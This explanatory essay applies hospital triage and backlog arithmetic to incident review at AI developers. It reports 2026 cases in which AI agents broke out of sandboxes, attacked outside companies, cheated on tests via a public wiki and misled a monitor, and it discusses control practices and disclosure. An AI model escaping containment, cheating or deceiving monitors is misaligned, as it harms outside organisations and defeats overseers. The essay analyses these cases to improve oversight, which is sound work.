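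OpenAI's September pause shows the difference most clearly. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed training on 1 October, after testing its defences with teams of agents and repairing the flaws they found. Its broad review of past agent activity was still going on when it announced the restart on 23 October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)), so finishing the review was evidently not a condition for restarting. That is defensible if the repairs prevent similar incidents, but the unread logs may still contain misbehaviour of a kind the repairs don't address.

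Anthropic's April freeze on environment changes is the closest case to a halt caused by overloaded reviewers. It did not stop training as a whole. During the freeze, owners tested and repaired their environments, and each repaired environment had to pass review again before anyone could train on it. Anthropic also wanted the freeze so it could clean up the code that had accidentally let some runs train on a model's private reasoning.

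Anthropic later tested what happens when flawed environments get through review by training a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, and none of the ordinary models tested misbehaved to the same degree. The flaws were far more concentrated than in a normal training run, but the experiment still supports slowing the supply of environments when reviewers can't keep up.

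Anthropic also applied the review-based rule on a small scale after the summer pause. At the end of August, some high-risk environments were still shut until a person had reviewed them, so their restart depended on review capacity. Others were waiting for an updated classifier.

### Cost, competition and silence

Pauses are expensive. OpenAI wrote that its stronger security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored.

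Leaving a source running also has a drawback, which is a larger backlog to clear later. If the invented team pauses a source that produces half of its surge cases, arrivals fall from 240 hours a day to 120, and the daily shortfall falls from 168 hours to 48. Each day of the pause avoids 120 hours of review, which the team would need ten days to clear afterwards with its 12 spare hours a day.

This saving disappears if the owners rerun all the postponed tests unchanged, because the same cases then arrive later. To keep it, the owners have to fix the cause, cancel some of the runs or spread them out.

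A pause can also be partial. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided workload by workload what could restart. When it moved Astra's work to more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment research. This is sensible because a blanket pause can stop the people working on the repair.

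Competition makes pausing harder to accept. InfoCom reports that OpenAI complained its pause put it at a disadvantage when it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), Anthropic similarly warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Anthropic had committed to pausing if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026 (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes President Trump making the objection at the national level, refusing to go "putting on brakes" while the United States leads China.

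The pauses so far have been short, however. Two weeks after OpenAI announced its August slowdown, it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. A developer acting alone may be able to pause for a few weeks, but a pause of many months probably needs an agreement between rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the whole industry should improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up.

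Rivals would need to be able to check such an agreement. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, so outsiders can't confirm that it moved. A limit based on review would be easier to audit, because an outside evaluator with access to the records could compare the number of runs with the number of unfinished cases.

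A limit based on review also gives people a reason to report less. If every reported case brings a test closer to a pause, the test's owners may set the software to flag less, or call an escape "expected behaviour". Suppose reporting an incident pauses the test for one day, and an independent check would find one in ten hidden incidents. The owners would then lose less time on average by hiding incidents, unless the penalty for being caught is more than ten days of pause.

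Very large penalties would push people to hide incidents more carefully, so it is better to raise the chance of finding incidents. The software that flags them should belong to someone other than the owners of the runs, and reviewers should sample unflagged runs. The limit should count unfinished cases, not reported ones. An owner who reports promptly and supplies good logs can then restart sooner than one who makes reviewers search for the evidence.

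### Why new reviewers slow the team first

Developers can also move people from other work. Besides the about 150 product engineers Anthropic moved in April, some of its researchers temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. In the autumn, according to Mynavi News, Anthropic moved dozens more technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving over 100 others. OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety during its August slowdown (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

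Much of this work, such as hardening systems, prevents future incidents but doesn't add people to read the cases already waiting. New reviewers usually slow a team down at first. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM, described the problem in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975): "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He called this statement, now known as Brooks's law, an oversimplification.

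Brooks's reasons were that experienced people have to stop working to train newcomers, that some work can't be divided, and that the number of pairs of people who may need to talk to each other grows much faster than the team. A team of $n$ people has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so going from 12 people to 24 raises the number from 66 to 276.

Most incident reviews are easier to divide among people than programming is, because two reviewers can read unrelated logs without talking to each other. Reconstructing how hundreds of agents broke into another company is harder to divide, and is more like the work Brooks described. Training new reviewers takes time in both cases.

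Suppose the invented team borrows twelve people for three hours a day each. For the first five days, the newcomers review nothing and take up 36 hours of the experienced reviewers' time each day, so the team loses 180 hours. After that, the newcomers contribute 36 hours a day in total, but experienced reviewers still spend 12 hours a day training them and checking their decisions, so the team gains 24 hours a day. It recovers the lost time in another 7.5 days and breaks even after 12.5 days. If the team borrowed these people on the first day of a ten-day surge, it would be 60 hours worse off when the surge ended.

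The six reviewers the team borrowed in the earlier example helped immediately because they already knew the work. An organisation can prepare such reviewers by training people from other teams in quiet months and having them review a few real cases each quarter.

The engineers who run a paused source are also well placed to help with review, because they know its logs and the pause has freed some of their time. They can gather evidence and explain how a system works, but someone else should decide whether to dismiss a flag, since the engineers have an interest in clearing their own tests.

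### Clearing the backlog

The invented team has deferred 1,350 hours of work, with 450 on B cases and 900 on C cases, the least urgent class. The table compares ways of dealing with these hours. It leaves out the time needed to reread old cases and the newcomers' unproductive first week.

| Choice | Deferred hours | Spare hours a day | Days to clear | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | 1,350 | 12 | 112.5 | Outside organisations delete logs before anyone asks for them |
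| Borrow twelve people after the surge | 1,350 | 36 | 37.5 | Newcomers misjudge cases, and their own teams fall behind |
| Close class C unfinished | 450 | 12 | 37.5 | Serious cases ranked as C stay hidden |
| Pause half the source during the surge | 350 | 12 | 29 | The developer loses useful runs, and owners report less |

Borrowing people and closing class C both take 37.5 days, because the borrowed people add 900 hours in that time and the C cases need 900 hours. With the unproductive first week, borrowing takes about 46 days, still well under half of what the team would need alone. Doing both would take 12.5 days, not counting the delay from the first week.

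The last row assumes that the paused source produces half the cases in every class and that the pause lasts all ten days. The daily work, including the fix for the D cases and the sampling, then comes to 107 hours. The team defers 35 hours of work a day instead of 135.

Closing C cases after minimal review is safer than closing them before it, because by then someone has checked that the activity has stopped and sent any urgent notices. The team mostly loses the chance to learn from the closed cases. That could still matter, because even if a random sample of 60 contains nothing serious, up to about 50 of the surge's 1,000 C cases could be serious. The team should keep the logs of the closed cases so that anyone who later sees a pattern can reopen the cases.

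Borrowed people can find those serious cases, but only if they recognise them. Their early decisions therefore need a second reader.

A pause is easier to reverse than a missed case, so a developer that controls the source should usually try it first. However, the pause has to come early. If the team waits until day 8, seven days of work have already been deferred, and the team ends the surge with 1,050 hours of deferred work instead of 350.

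## How triage goes wrong and how to detect it

A team can clear its backlog on schedule and still misjudge many of the cases. If a reviewer closes a break-in as a harmless test run, the records show one more case finished on time. The team therefore has to measure its mistakes separately to know how good its decisions are.

Under-triage is ranking a serious case too low, so that it waits while the harm continues. Over-triage is ranking a minor case too high, which takes time from serious ones. Trauma hospitals have counted both errors for decades. *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol* gives the figures for a Norwegian trauma centre, where a specialist team should meet every badly injured patient:

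| | Badly injured | Not badly injured |
|---|---|---|
| Trauma team called | 419 | 670 (over-triage) |
| Trauma team not called | 166 (under-triage) | not needed for either rate |

The two rates have different denominators. Under-triage is the share of badly injured patients who did not get a team, and over-triage is the share of patients with a team who did not need one:

$$\text{under-triage} = \frac{166}{166+419} = 28\% \qquad \text{over-triage} = \frac{670}{670+419} = 62\%$$

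The hospital then introduced two levels of response, a full team and a smaller one. Under-triage fell to 19%, while over-triage rose to 72%. Much of the extra over-triage fell on the smaller teams, where 86% of patients were not badly injured, compared with 53% for the full teams. An incident team could similarly reduce the staff time spent on over-triage by giving doubtful cases ten minutes with one reviewer instead of a full investigation.

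### What error rates hospitals accept

The American College of Surgeons recommends keeping under-triage below 5% and over-triage below 50%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*. Surgeons tolerate more over-triage because a missed injury can kill, while sending a team unnecessarily mostly wastes money. These targets may be unattainable. Researchers examined the records of more than 93,000 adults first seen at hospitals without a trauma centre and found under-triage of 69% and over-triage of 53%.

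Both rates also depend on definitions. *A regional trauma system to optimize the pre-hospital triage of trauma patients* reports under-triage of 17.6% in the northern French Alps if under-triage includes every badly injured patient admitted to a small hospital. The rate for the same patients is 8.5% if it includes only those who later had to move to a larger hospital or who died in the small one. An incident team that changes its definition of "serious" during a surge can halve its error rate without making better decisions.

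Over-triage also tends to be high where serious cases are rare. In *Trauma team activation for pediatric patients in Denmark*, it ranged from 81% to 95% at four centres, probably because few of the injured children were badly hurt. A high rate in a team that looks for rare incidents therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its reviewers are careless.

The harm from under-triage is also easy to underestimate. *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre* found that 19% of under-triaged patients died within 30 days, compared with 16% of correctly triaged patients. After adjusting for injury severity, the odds of death were 2.3 times as high for the under-triaged patients. People tend to miss the less obvious injuries, so the raw comparison understated the harm.

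### How accurate a quick sort is

Ambulance crews using START, the colour-tag method described earlier, do well in drills. In *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time*, responders sorted 83.6% of 1,090 simulated casualties correctly, over-triaged 12.6% and under-triaged 3.7%. These are shares of all casualties, so they can't be compared directly with the Norwegian rates.

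Results with real patients are worse. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* describes a study of 100 injured patients in which START over-triaged 12% and under-triaged 33%. Only about one in seven of the patients who should have received a red tag got one. Drill casualties probably have signs that fit the categories better than real patients' signs do.

A study of a real train crash, summarised in *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*, found substantial over-triage. The START triage method identified every patient who needed a red tag, which marks those needing immediate treatment, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 16% to 100%, as it would for a sample of two patients. A review team that has caught all of its three or four serious cases has similarly little evidence about how many it would miss.

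### Whether over-triage costs lives

Over-triage normally wastes resources more than it does other harm. Eric Frykberg, a trauma surgeon, argued that in a disaster it can also cause deaths, because minor cases crowd out critical ones. In *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings* (Frykberg, 2002), he compared ten bombings or groups of bombings for which he could calculate both the over-triage rate and the share of critically injured survivors who later died.

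| Bombing | Over-triage | Critically injured survivors | Of these, died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guildford | 8% | 22 | 0 |
| Craigavon | 20% | 113 | 5 (4%) |
| Oklahoma City | 37% | 52 | 5 (10%) |
| Tower of London | 47% | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Buenos Aires | 56% | 14 | 4 (29%) |
| Birmingham | 57% | 9 | 2 (22%) |
| Bologna | 74% | 48 | 11 (23%) |
| Cu Chi, Vietnam | 75% | 3 | 1 (33%) |
| Old Bailey, London | 79% | 4 | 1 (25%) |
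| Beirut | 80% | 19 | 7 (37%) |

The correlation is 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight line, but some of the counts are tiny. Cu Chi and the Old Bailey each had one death among the critically injured, and if both patients had survived, the correlation would have been about 0.41.

Conditions that better triage would not have changed may also have caused both the over-triage and the deaths. Cu Chi and Beirut were far from large civilian hospitals. Frykberg himself points out that in such places everyone has to be evacuated, which counts as over-triage, and that the long journey delays treatment. In Beirut, Bologna, Buenos Aires and Oklahoma City, buildings at least partly collapsed, which makes injuries more severe.

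Later evidence is mixed. After the London bombings of July 2005, ambulance crews gave 55 patients priority, but only 20 people were critically injured, so over-triage was about 64%. Three of the 20 died (15%), about half the share in Buenos Aires, where over-triage was lower. *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (2007) used a computer simulation and found that deaths could rise or fall with over-triage, depending on what caused it. If crews label more patients critical to miss fewer critical cases, over-triage may rise while deaths fall. In every scenario, the number of critical patients per staffed treatment unit affected deaths more than over-triage did.

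The hypothetical team's figures suggest why capacity would matter more. The team gets ten cases a day in class A, the most serious, and they take 40 of its 72 review hours. Suppose a reviewer takes an hour to notice that a minor case has been wrongly ranked as an A. The team can then handle 32 of these mistakes a day, an over-triage rate of 76%, and still finish all ten real A cases that day, delaying only less serious work. Above that rate, some real A cases have to wait. If half the reviewers were ill, the team would have only 36 hours, and some real A cases would have to wait even with no over-triage.

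A team with spare capacity should lean towards over-triage, and one near its limit should track how many hours it spends on false alarms. The ten bombings Frykberg studied are too few and too different to establish a threshold.

### Alert fatigue

Over-triage may also cause alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss warnings, including correct ones, after seeing too many. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns developers that its monitor can flag legitimate activity and miss real problems. A reviewer who sees false alarms every day but rarely learns of the misses may come to distrust the monitor's flags and assume nothing is wrong when it raises none.

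In a 2017 study, Jessica Ancker and colleagues used electronic records from January 2010 to June 2013 to examine how often 112 primary care clinicians in a network of community health centres accepted reminders. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, the clinician was 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. But clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

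The study was observational, and clinicians are sometimes right to ignore a reminder. Still, the pattern suggests that repeated reminders harm attention more than a busy week does. If the same is true of incident review, merging duplicate flags would save reviewers time and also help them stay attentive. Nobody has shown that it is, and reading logs all day is quite different from seeing a reminder during an appointment.

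### Five warning signs

A team can look for signs of these errors in its own records. Each measure in the table can mislead.

| Warning sign | Measure | Misleading reading |
|---|---|---|
| Severity ratings drift down as the backlog grows | New ratings of old cases, put back in the queue unannounced | Reviewers recognise the old cases and repeat the earlier rating |
| Cases close just before a deadline | Share of last-hour closures that a second reader overturns, compared with other closures | Work in deadline order also bunches closures, with no loss of quality |
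| Nobody reviews one category | Days since the last full review in each category | Reviewers may have filed its cases under another name |
| Reporters fall silent | Reports from people per thousand runs, by team | Reports also fall when someone fixes the problem |
| Deferred cases pass their return dates | Share past the original date, ignoring any new date | The figure is zero until the first dates arrive |

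A team can check whether its severity ratings are drifting by having reviewers re-rate a fixed set of old cases. If reviewers rated 12 of 20 old cases serious before the surge and now rate 7 of the same 20 serious, their standard has probably slipped. The share of all cases rated serious is a less reliable measure because it also changes with the mix of cases. If a faulty test adds 100 harmless flags to the invented team's 240 daily cases, the share of A cases falls from 4.2% to 2.9% even if every rating is right.

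A cluster of cases closed just before a deadline, like the one English hospitals had with their four-hour target, shows only that the deadline influences people. If a second reader overturns 12% of the cases closed in the last hour before the deadline but only 4% of the others, reviewers are probably rushing. If the second reader overturns 4% of both groups, the clustering is likely harmless.

An average can hide a neglected category. *Overtriage and undertriage in a prehospital system over 7 years* found no significant change in overall under-triage from year to year. Yet 95.7% of cancer-related calls in 2005 were under-triaged, while every other category was below 9%. The next year the cancer figure was 0.6%. The 2005 figure may have been a recording error, but someone had to look at the categories separately to notice it.

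Counting reviews by category can't reveal a problem that has no category. OpenAI has tried a more open-ended search, in which AI models look through past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, consider whether the chatbot caused it, and group their findings into themes. An incident team could similarly read a few random cases without a checklist and look for problems the existing labels don't describe.

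A fall in staff reports is the hardest sign to interpret, because safer models and discouraged staff both lead to fewer reports. One check is to count how many of the incidents that software or outsiders discovered had already come to an employee's attention. If employees had noticed most of them but reported few, the fall suggests that staff are discouraged from reporting.

Missed return dates are a late warning that a team has deferred too much work. Suppose the invented team sets a return date 30 days ahead for each case it defers in the surge. On day 30, the dashboard shows no overdue cases. By the end of day 40, all the dates have passed, but the team has had only 360 spare hours for 1,350 hours of deferred work, so about 73% of that work is overdue. A manager could have known on day 10 that the dates were unrealistic, because 1,350 hours of work at 12 spare hours a day takes 112.5 days.

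### Blind re-review

All of these figures come from the decisions the team wants to check. Blind re-review gives the team an independent comparison. Someone draws a random sample of finished cases, hides the original ratings and conclusions, and gives the evidence to a reviewer who has not seen the cases. The original and new reviewers then compare results and settle any disagreement with a third person.

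Simple agreement can look much better than it is when serious cases are rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 cases. Both rate four of them serious, each rates another three serious that the other doesn't, and neither rates the remaining 90 serious. They agree on 94 cases, but of the ten that at least one of them considered serious, they agree on only four. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance:

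$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.94, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Each reviewer rates 7% of cases serious, so $p_e$ is 0.07² + 0.93², or about 0.87. Kappa is therefore 0.54.

The direction of disagreements is often more useful than their number. If the original and second reviewers disagree on 20 cases and each gives the higher rating about half the time, the instructions are probably unclear. If the second reviewer gives the higher rating in 16 of the 20, the first ratings are probably too low, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 85 times. Disagreements that cluster in one category suggest that its reports lack information. If they cluster at the end of shifts, tiredness is a likely cause.

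Reviewers should be compared on the same cases. The Norwegian study of field triage reported under-triage of 2% for anaesthetists and 17% for paramedics, and concluded that anaesthetists sort patients more precisely. Sandberg (2009), in *Field triage in trauma*, objected that dispatchers send the anaesthetists' helicopters to suspected major injuries, while paramedics go to every sort of call. Similarly, a reviewer who handles only break-ins will miss fewer of them than a colleague who must find them among hundreds of harmless flags.

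Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong, for instance if a model's excuses mislead both, as they misled Anthropic's monitor. When an agent might have reached outside systems, the second reviewer should therefore see its actions before its explanation.

Re-reviewing a random sample is a poor way to find rare misses. If the hypothetical team's sort left 20 of the surge's 100 serious cases among 2,240 low-ranked ones, a random sample of 100 low-ranked cases would contain none of the 20 about 40% of the time. The sample would be much more useful for checking whether reviewers apply the same standard, because every case in it provides some information about that.

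### How OpenAI classified the wiki incident

The category assigned to an incident can determine how fast an organisation responds, even when nobody thinks of the category as a priority. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a mostly dormant German programming wiki, where they helped one another cheat on tests. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), visits from OpenAI's network began on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. OpenAI publicly confirmed the episode on 5 September, 76 days after those visits began and only after Reuters and a group of independent researchers had reported it.

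In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI wrote that it had historically treated misalignment, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, largely as a research question and reported it in research publications such as system cards. It handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and disclosed it the day after contacting Hugging Face. It considered the wiki episode "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared", which included agents using the internet in unintended ways.

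The explanation is plausible, since writing on a wiki that anyone can edit is far less serious than breaking into a company. But similar behaviour can affect different people. The wiki's moderator had to delete the agents' pages, and a research paper about similar behaviour elsewhere would not have told the moderator who was responsible. If OpenAI had first asked whether the agents had affected anyone outside the company, it would have had a reason to notify the wiki promptly, whatever the case's category.

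Critics interpret OpenAI's silence less charitably. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the episode for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any company lawyers had pressured employees, but this does not address the claim about executives. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said OpenAI had refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki, but did not confirm when.

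None of this shows why OpenAI kept the case private. It may have relied in good faith on an outdated classification, wanted to avoid more bad publicity during the Hugging Face investigation, or both. The employees are anonymous, and OpenAI gave its reasons only after the story was public. A record dated June showing who classified the case and why would be much better evidence than either account.

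On 16 September, eleven days after its statement, OpenAI published the disclosure framework it had promised. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams, who assign it to one of the three tracks described earlier. The company can issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating. It also released six reports on earlier cases, one from October 2025.

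According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI cautioned that the six reports were not comprehensive and did not show how often such behaviour occurs. The company also said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slow track, which has no fixed deadline. The framework would therefore have let OpenAI take longer over its most serious case than it did. The wiki episode might have gone on the same track, because it also affected an outsider.

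The framework lets employees who are overruled on a classification appeal to senior leadership. But if Reuters's sources are right, some senior leaders wanted the wiki case kept quiet. An appeal to someone outside that chain of command, such as a board committee or an independent evaluator, would be a stronger check. Outsiders can also track how many incidents OpenAI discloses before anyone else reports them. By mid-September, it had acknowledged several only after others reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

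## Applying the rules in an AI developer's safety team

The arithmetic of backlogs applies to any team with more work than hours, including an AI developer's safety team. The rules about what to do first are harder to transfer, because people wrote them for patients, pilots and software flaws. A triage nurse can assume that one patient's bleeding is no sign that the next patient is bleeding too, that she can reach most patients before they get much worse, and that she has no stake in how serious the injuries turn out to be. A safety team can't fully rely on any of these assumptions, but unlike the nurse, it can to some extent go back and examine a case as it was earlier.

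In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA addressed some of these differences in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

### One cause, many incidents

Copies of a model share the same weights, so if one agent finds a way out of its test environment, others in the same position may find it too. If a developer runs 5,000 copies in a test and 1.5% of them try to escape, shutting down the one that set off an alarm leaves about 74 others that will try. A reviewer should therefore find out how many agents run the same model with the same access before judging how bad the incident is.

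The common cause can also lie outside the model. TechRadar reported that the test machines in Anthropic's July break-ins were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with the company's evaluation partner. Correcting that mistake would have prevented more harm than a careful review of any single break-in. A group of incidents can also become more serious as it grows, even if no single incident does. Each forgotten account in class D stays as harmless as it was, but another 100 arrive every day until someone fixes the setting.

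However, a group may have more than one cause. Cutting off the internet would not have repaired the two faults that Anthropic later found in the models. A team should therefore keep a group open after the repair until it has seen enough clean runs. If 1.5% of runs misbehaved before, the team needs about 200 clean runs in a row, because a streak that long would happen only 5% of the time at the old rate.

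### Agents that act before anyone reads the alert

At a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, some of the more than 400 participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, MeriTalk reports. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds takes 90 in the 15 minutes the invented team has to acknowledge an A case, and 360 in the hour it has to contain it. At that rate, 700 agents working together, about as many as attacked Hugging Face, would take 252,000 actions in that hour. For runs that could reach outsiders, software should therefore pause the agent before people review the case.

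Whether automatic pausing is worthwhile depends on how many flags are false. The screen in the earlier example produced about 1,050 flags for each harmful run. If software paused every flagged run and each needless pause did one point of damage, pausing would reduce total damage only if the harmful run would otherwise do more than about 1,050 points of damage before a person reached it. An A case would take over five days to do that much damage. With a false-flag rate of 0.01% instead of 1%, the break-even point would be about 11 points.

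Planting "canaries", as the agencies recommend, is one way to get better flags. These are decoys, such as a fake password, that an agent would normally touch only after leaving its permitted area. Suspending a run instead of ending it also helps, because its owners can then resume it after a false alarm.

Containment has to cover everything the agent can use. Isolating one machine may not be enough if the agent can use several tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's account of the workshop report. The team may also have to cancel the agent's permissions and credentials. If the agent stole those credentials from another company, only that company can cancel them, so telling the company is part of containment and shouldn't wait until the team's 24-hour notification limit.

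Teams can also contain more than they need to. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises preparing a decision tree that covers what a team can isolate without breaking working services and the consequences of doing nothing. This is a practitioner's advice, not a research finding, but both are much easier to work out when the team isn't handling an incident.

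### Logs that reviewers can return to

A developer that keeps its logs can still look up what an agent did months later. If it has also kept the model and the test environment, it can rerun the agent from any point, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The developer can therefore often wait until after the surge to work out why an agent misbehaved.

However, a rerun may not reproduce the original incident, because AI systems may respond differently under similar conditions. The workshop participants listed this as an obstacle to investigating incidents. In Anthropic's reruns, the model that had originally stopped its own attack usually carried on. A team can use reruns to estimate how likely a model is to do something, but it needs the original log to establish what the model did.

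The developer's logs also leave out much of what happened on the victim's side. TechRadar reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its model Gemini had broken into three companies in May. A victim that kept its logs for the usual 90 days could have deleted them by then. So the developer can delay analysing evidence it already holds, but it must immediately ask outsiders to save their logs.

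Keeping every log also creates a privacy risk, because prompts and outputs may contain people's private information. Workshop participants saw a tension between protecting this information and saving it for investigators. Staff should agree with the company's lawyers beforehand on which logs to keep, for how long, and who may read them.

### A developer that ranks its own failures

People who rank incidents at an AI developer are ranking evidence about their employer's product, and a high rank may delay a release. Drug companies have the same conflict of interest when they sort reports of side effects, but the FDA decides which reports they may postpone, while AI developers mostly make that decision themselves.

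OpenAI's silence about the wiki and Anthropic's first explanation of its break-ins each made the company involved look better than the facts that emerged later did. Each also has an innocent explanation, and neither case shows that an outsider with the same evidence would have done better. Still, the two cases are reason enough to add a check if it takes little effort.

The team can add a check with little extra work by letting someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on releases raise the rank of any case without a manager's consent. This person should not be able to lower ranks, because raising a case unnecessarily takes a few hours of review, while a wrongly lowered case may never get another look. This limit also gives the company less reason to put pressure on them. They need to see the whole list, including cases set aside in the first sort, or they can only correct mistakes among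 the cases someone chose to show them.

### The federal key practices

The agencies published ten voluntary practices on 16 October, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision. They define a "control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits their operator set, either on the task or to keep it under human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects no one outside the organisation. A near miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Under these definitions, an agent that tries to leave its sandbox and fails would usually be a near miss at most.

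The definition covers unauthorised payments and misuse of physical machinery as well as hacking, so a team that screens only for internet access will miss some control incidents. It excludes actions that an attacker caused, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. A reviewer often can't tell on the first day whether an attacker was involved, and the agent has to be stopped either way, so the exclusion is more useful for writing reports than for sorting cases.

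The agencies recommend that developers set clear severity criteria and scores for incidents and near misses. They don't supply a finished scale, so two developers could follow the advice and still give the same break-in different scores. The agencies list severity scores among their areas for future work.

For shutdowns, NIST, NSA and CISA want developers to write down how they intend to respond to defined scenarios, build software that enforces those responses, and have mechanisms that can quickly block or terminate an agent. National Law Review's summary of all ten practices adds that developers should automatically stop the affected runs and pause similar agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, shutdown policies should also cover failed controls and monitors that have stopped working or been tampered with.

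A monitor that has stopped working raises no flags, which can look the same as a safe day. A surge can have a similar effect, because a flag gives no protection until someone reads it. It would therefore be reasonable to treat a backlog of unread flags from a high-risk source as a monitor outage and pause that source, although this goes beyond the agencies' advice.

Developers should preserve model weights, training checkpoints, test environments, and network logs to the extent that an investigation needs them. They should also keep records of actions that the controls blocked, because an agent that attempted 50 break-ins and was blocked every time would look idle in a log of completed actions. Logs should be timestamped and tamper-resistant.

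Before restarting agents after an incident, a developer should:

- rebuild the model, test software and tool settings from copies it has verified
- repair or report the weaknesses the agent exploited
- check that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work
- confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it
- record the decision to restart and the risk that remains

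If the incident happened during training, the recovery should not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. For example, if a developer penalised a model only when a monitor caught it cheating, the model might learn to keep cheating without being caught.

Senior leaders should be satisfied that the risk is acceptable before anything restarts. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies want executives to be more personally involved in such decisions. Their involvement makes it clear who is responsible, but an independent check is still needed because executives also answer for release dates.

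### The missing rule for too few reviewers

The ten practices do not appear to address a shortage of reviewers. One covers preparing staff, through measures such as drills and outside auditors, but National Law Review's summary includes no rule for choosing among incidents when there are too many to review.

Several of the practices would add to the load. The agencies want people to verify the key facts of an incident, with cross-checks by models from outside the family that caused the incident. They also caution against relying only on AI to control AI. Yet Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models during tests because there is so much data. A developer that follows the advice will need more hours of human review than it uses now.

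If restart checks took six hours for each of the invented team's ten daily A cases, they would use 60 of its 72 hours. If the ten cases came from three test environments and the team checked each environment once, the checks would take 18 hours. The agencies already allow one risk assessment to cover several runs, and a team in a surge could likewise use one check for several restarts, provided the environments really are the same.

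### NIST's next steps and what reports should contain

NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, but has set no deadlines. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that cause harm. The split makes sense for writing procedures, but a developer should keep a single intake queue. With two queues, another case like OpenAI's wiki episode could be delayed because of how it was labelled.

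NIST also plans new work on logs, information sharing and tracing what agents do. It consulted a group on agent monitoring and containment about the October practices. According to ExecutiveGov, later phases may further address agent training and testing. TechRadar's author objects that the guidance is not written for organisations that are only victims of an agent's intrusion. It includes instructions for developers to notify these organisations, but little advice for the organisations on what to do next.

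Workshop participants wanted a common format for incident reports, along with detailed records of models, data sources, agents, identities and outside suppliers. The agencies recommend that voluntary reports to government describe the agent's unsanctioned actions, the reasons for them and any damage to a system. In a September policy brief, GovAI adds that it should be easier to establish whose agent was responsible.

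A review team could add three fields to the sorting form described earlier: the credentials the agent held, the other agents it communicated with, and the actions that controls blocked. The cause should have its own field, which reviewers can mark "unknown". Otherwise a report may be delayed for weeks while reviewers look for the cause, or someone may guess one to finish the form.

### Outside investigators have queues too

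GovAI wants regulators to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, to specify what data developers must preserve, and to check that developers carry out repairs. It also suggests testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. It argues that useful lessons were learned from the voluntary investigations so far, but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

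Those investigators are scarce. METR's first agreement with Anthropic allows eight weeks for four incidents. At that pace, a single outside team would need nearly four years to investigate the 100 serious cases in the invented team's ten-day surge. Johnson reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the two companies don't use established security firms. Such firms would add capacity, particularly for tracing what an agent did on a network, but they may be less prepared to investigate why the model did it.

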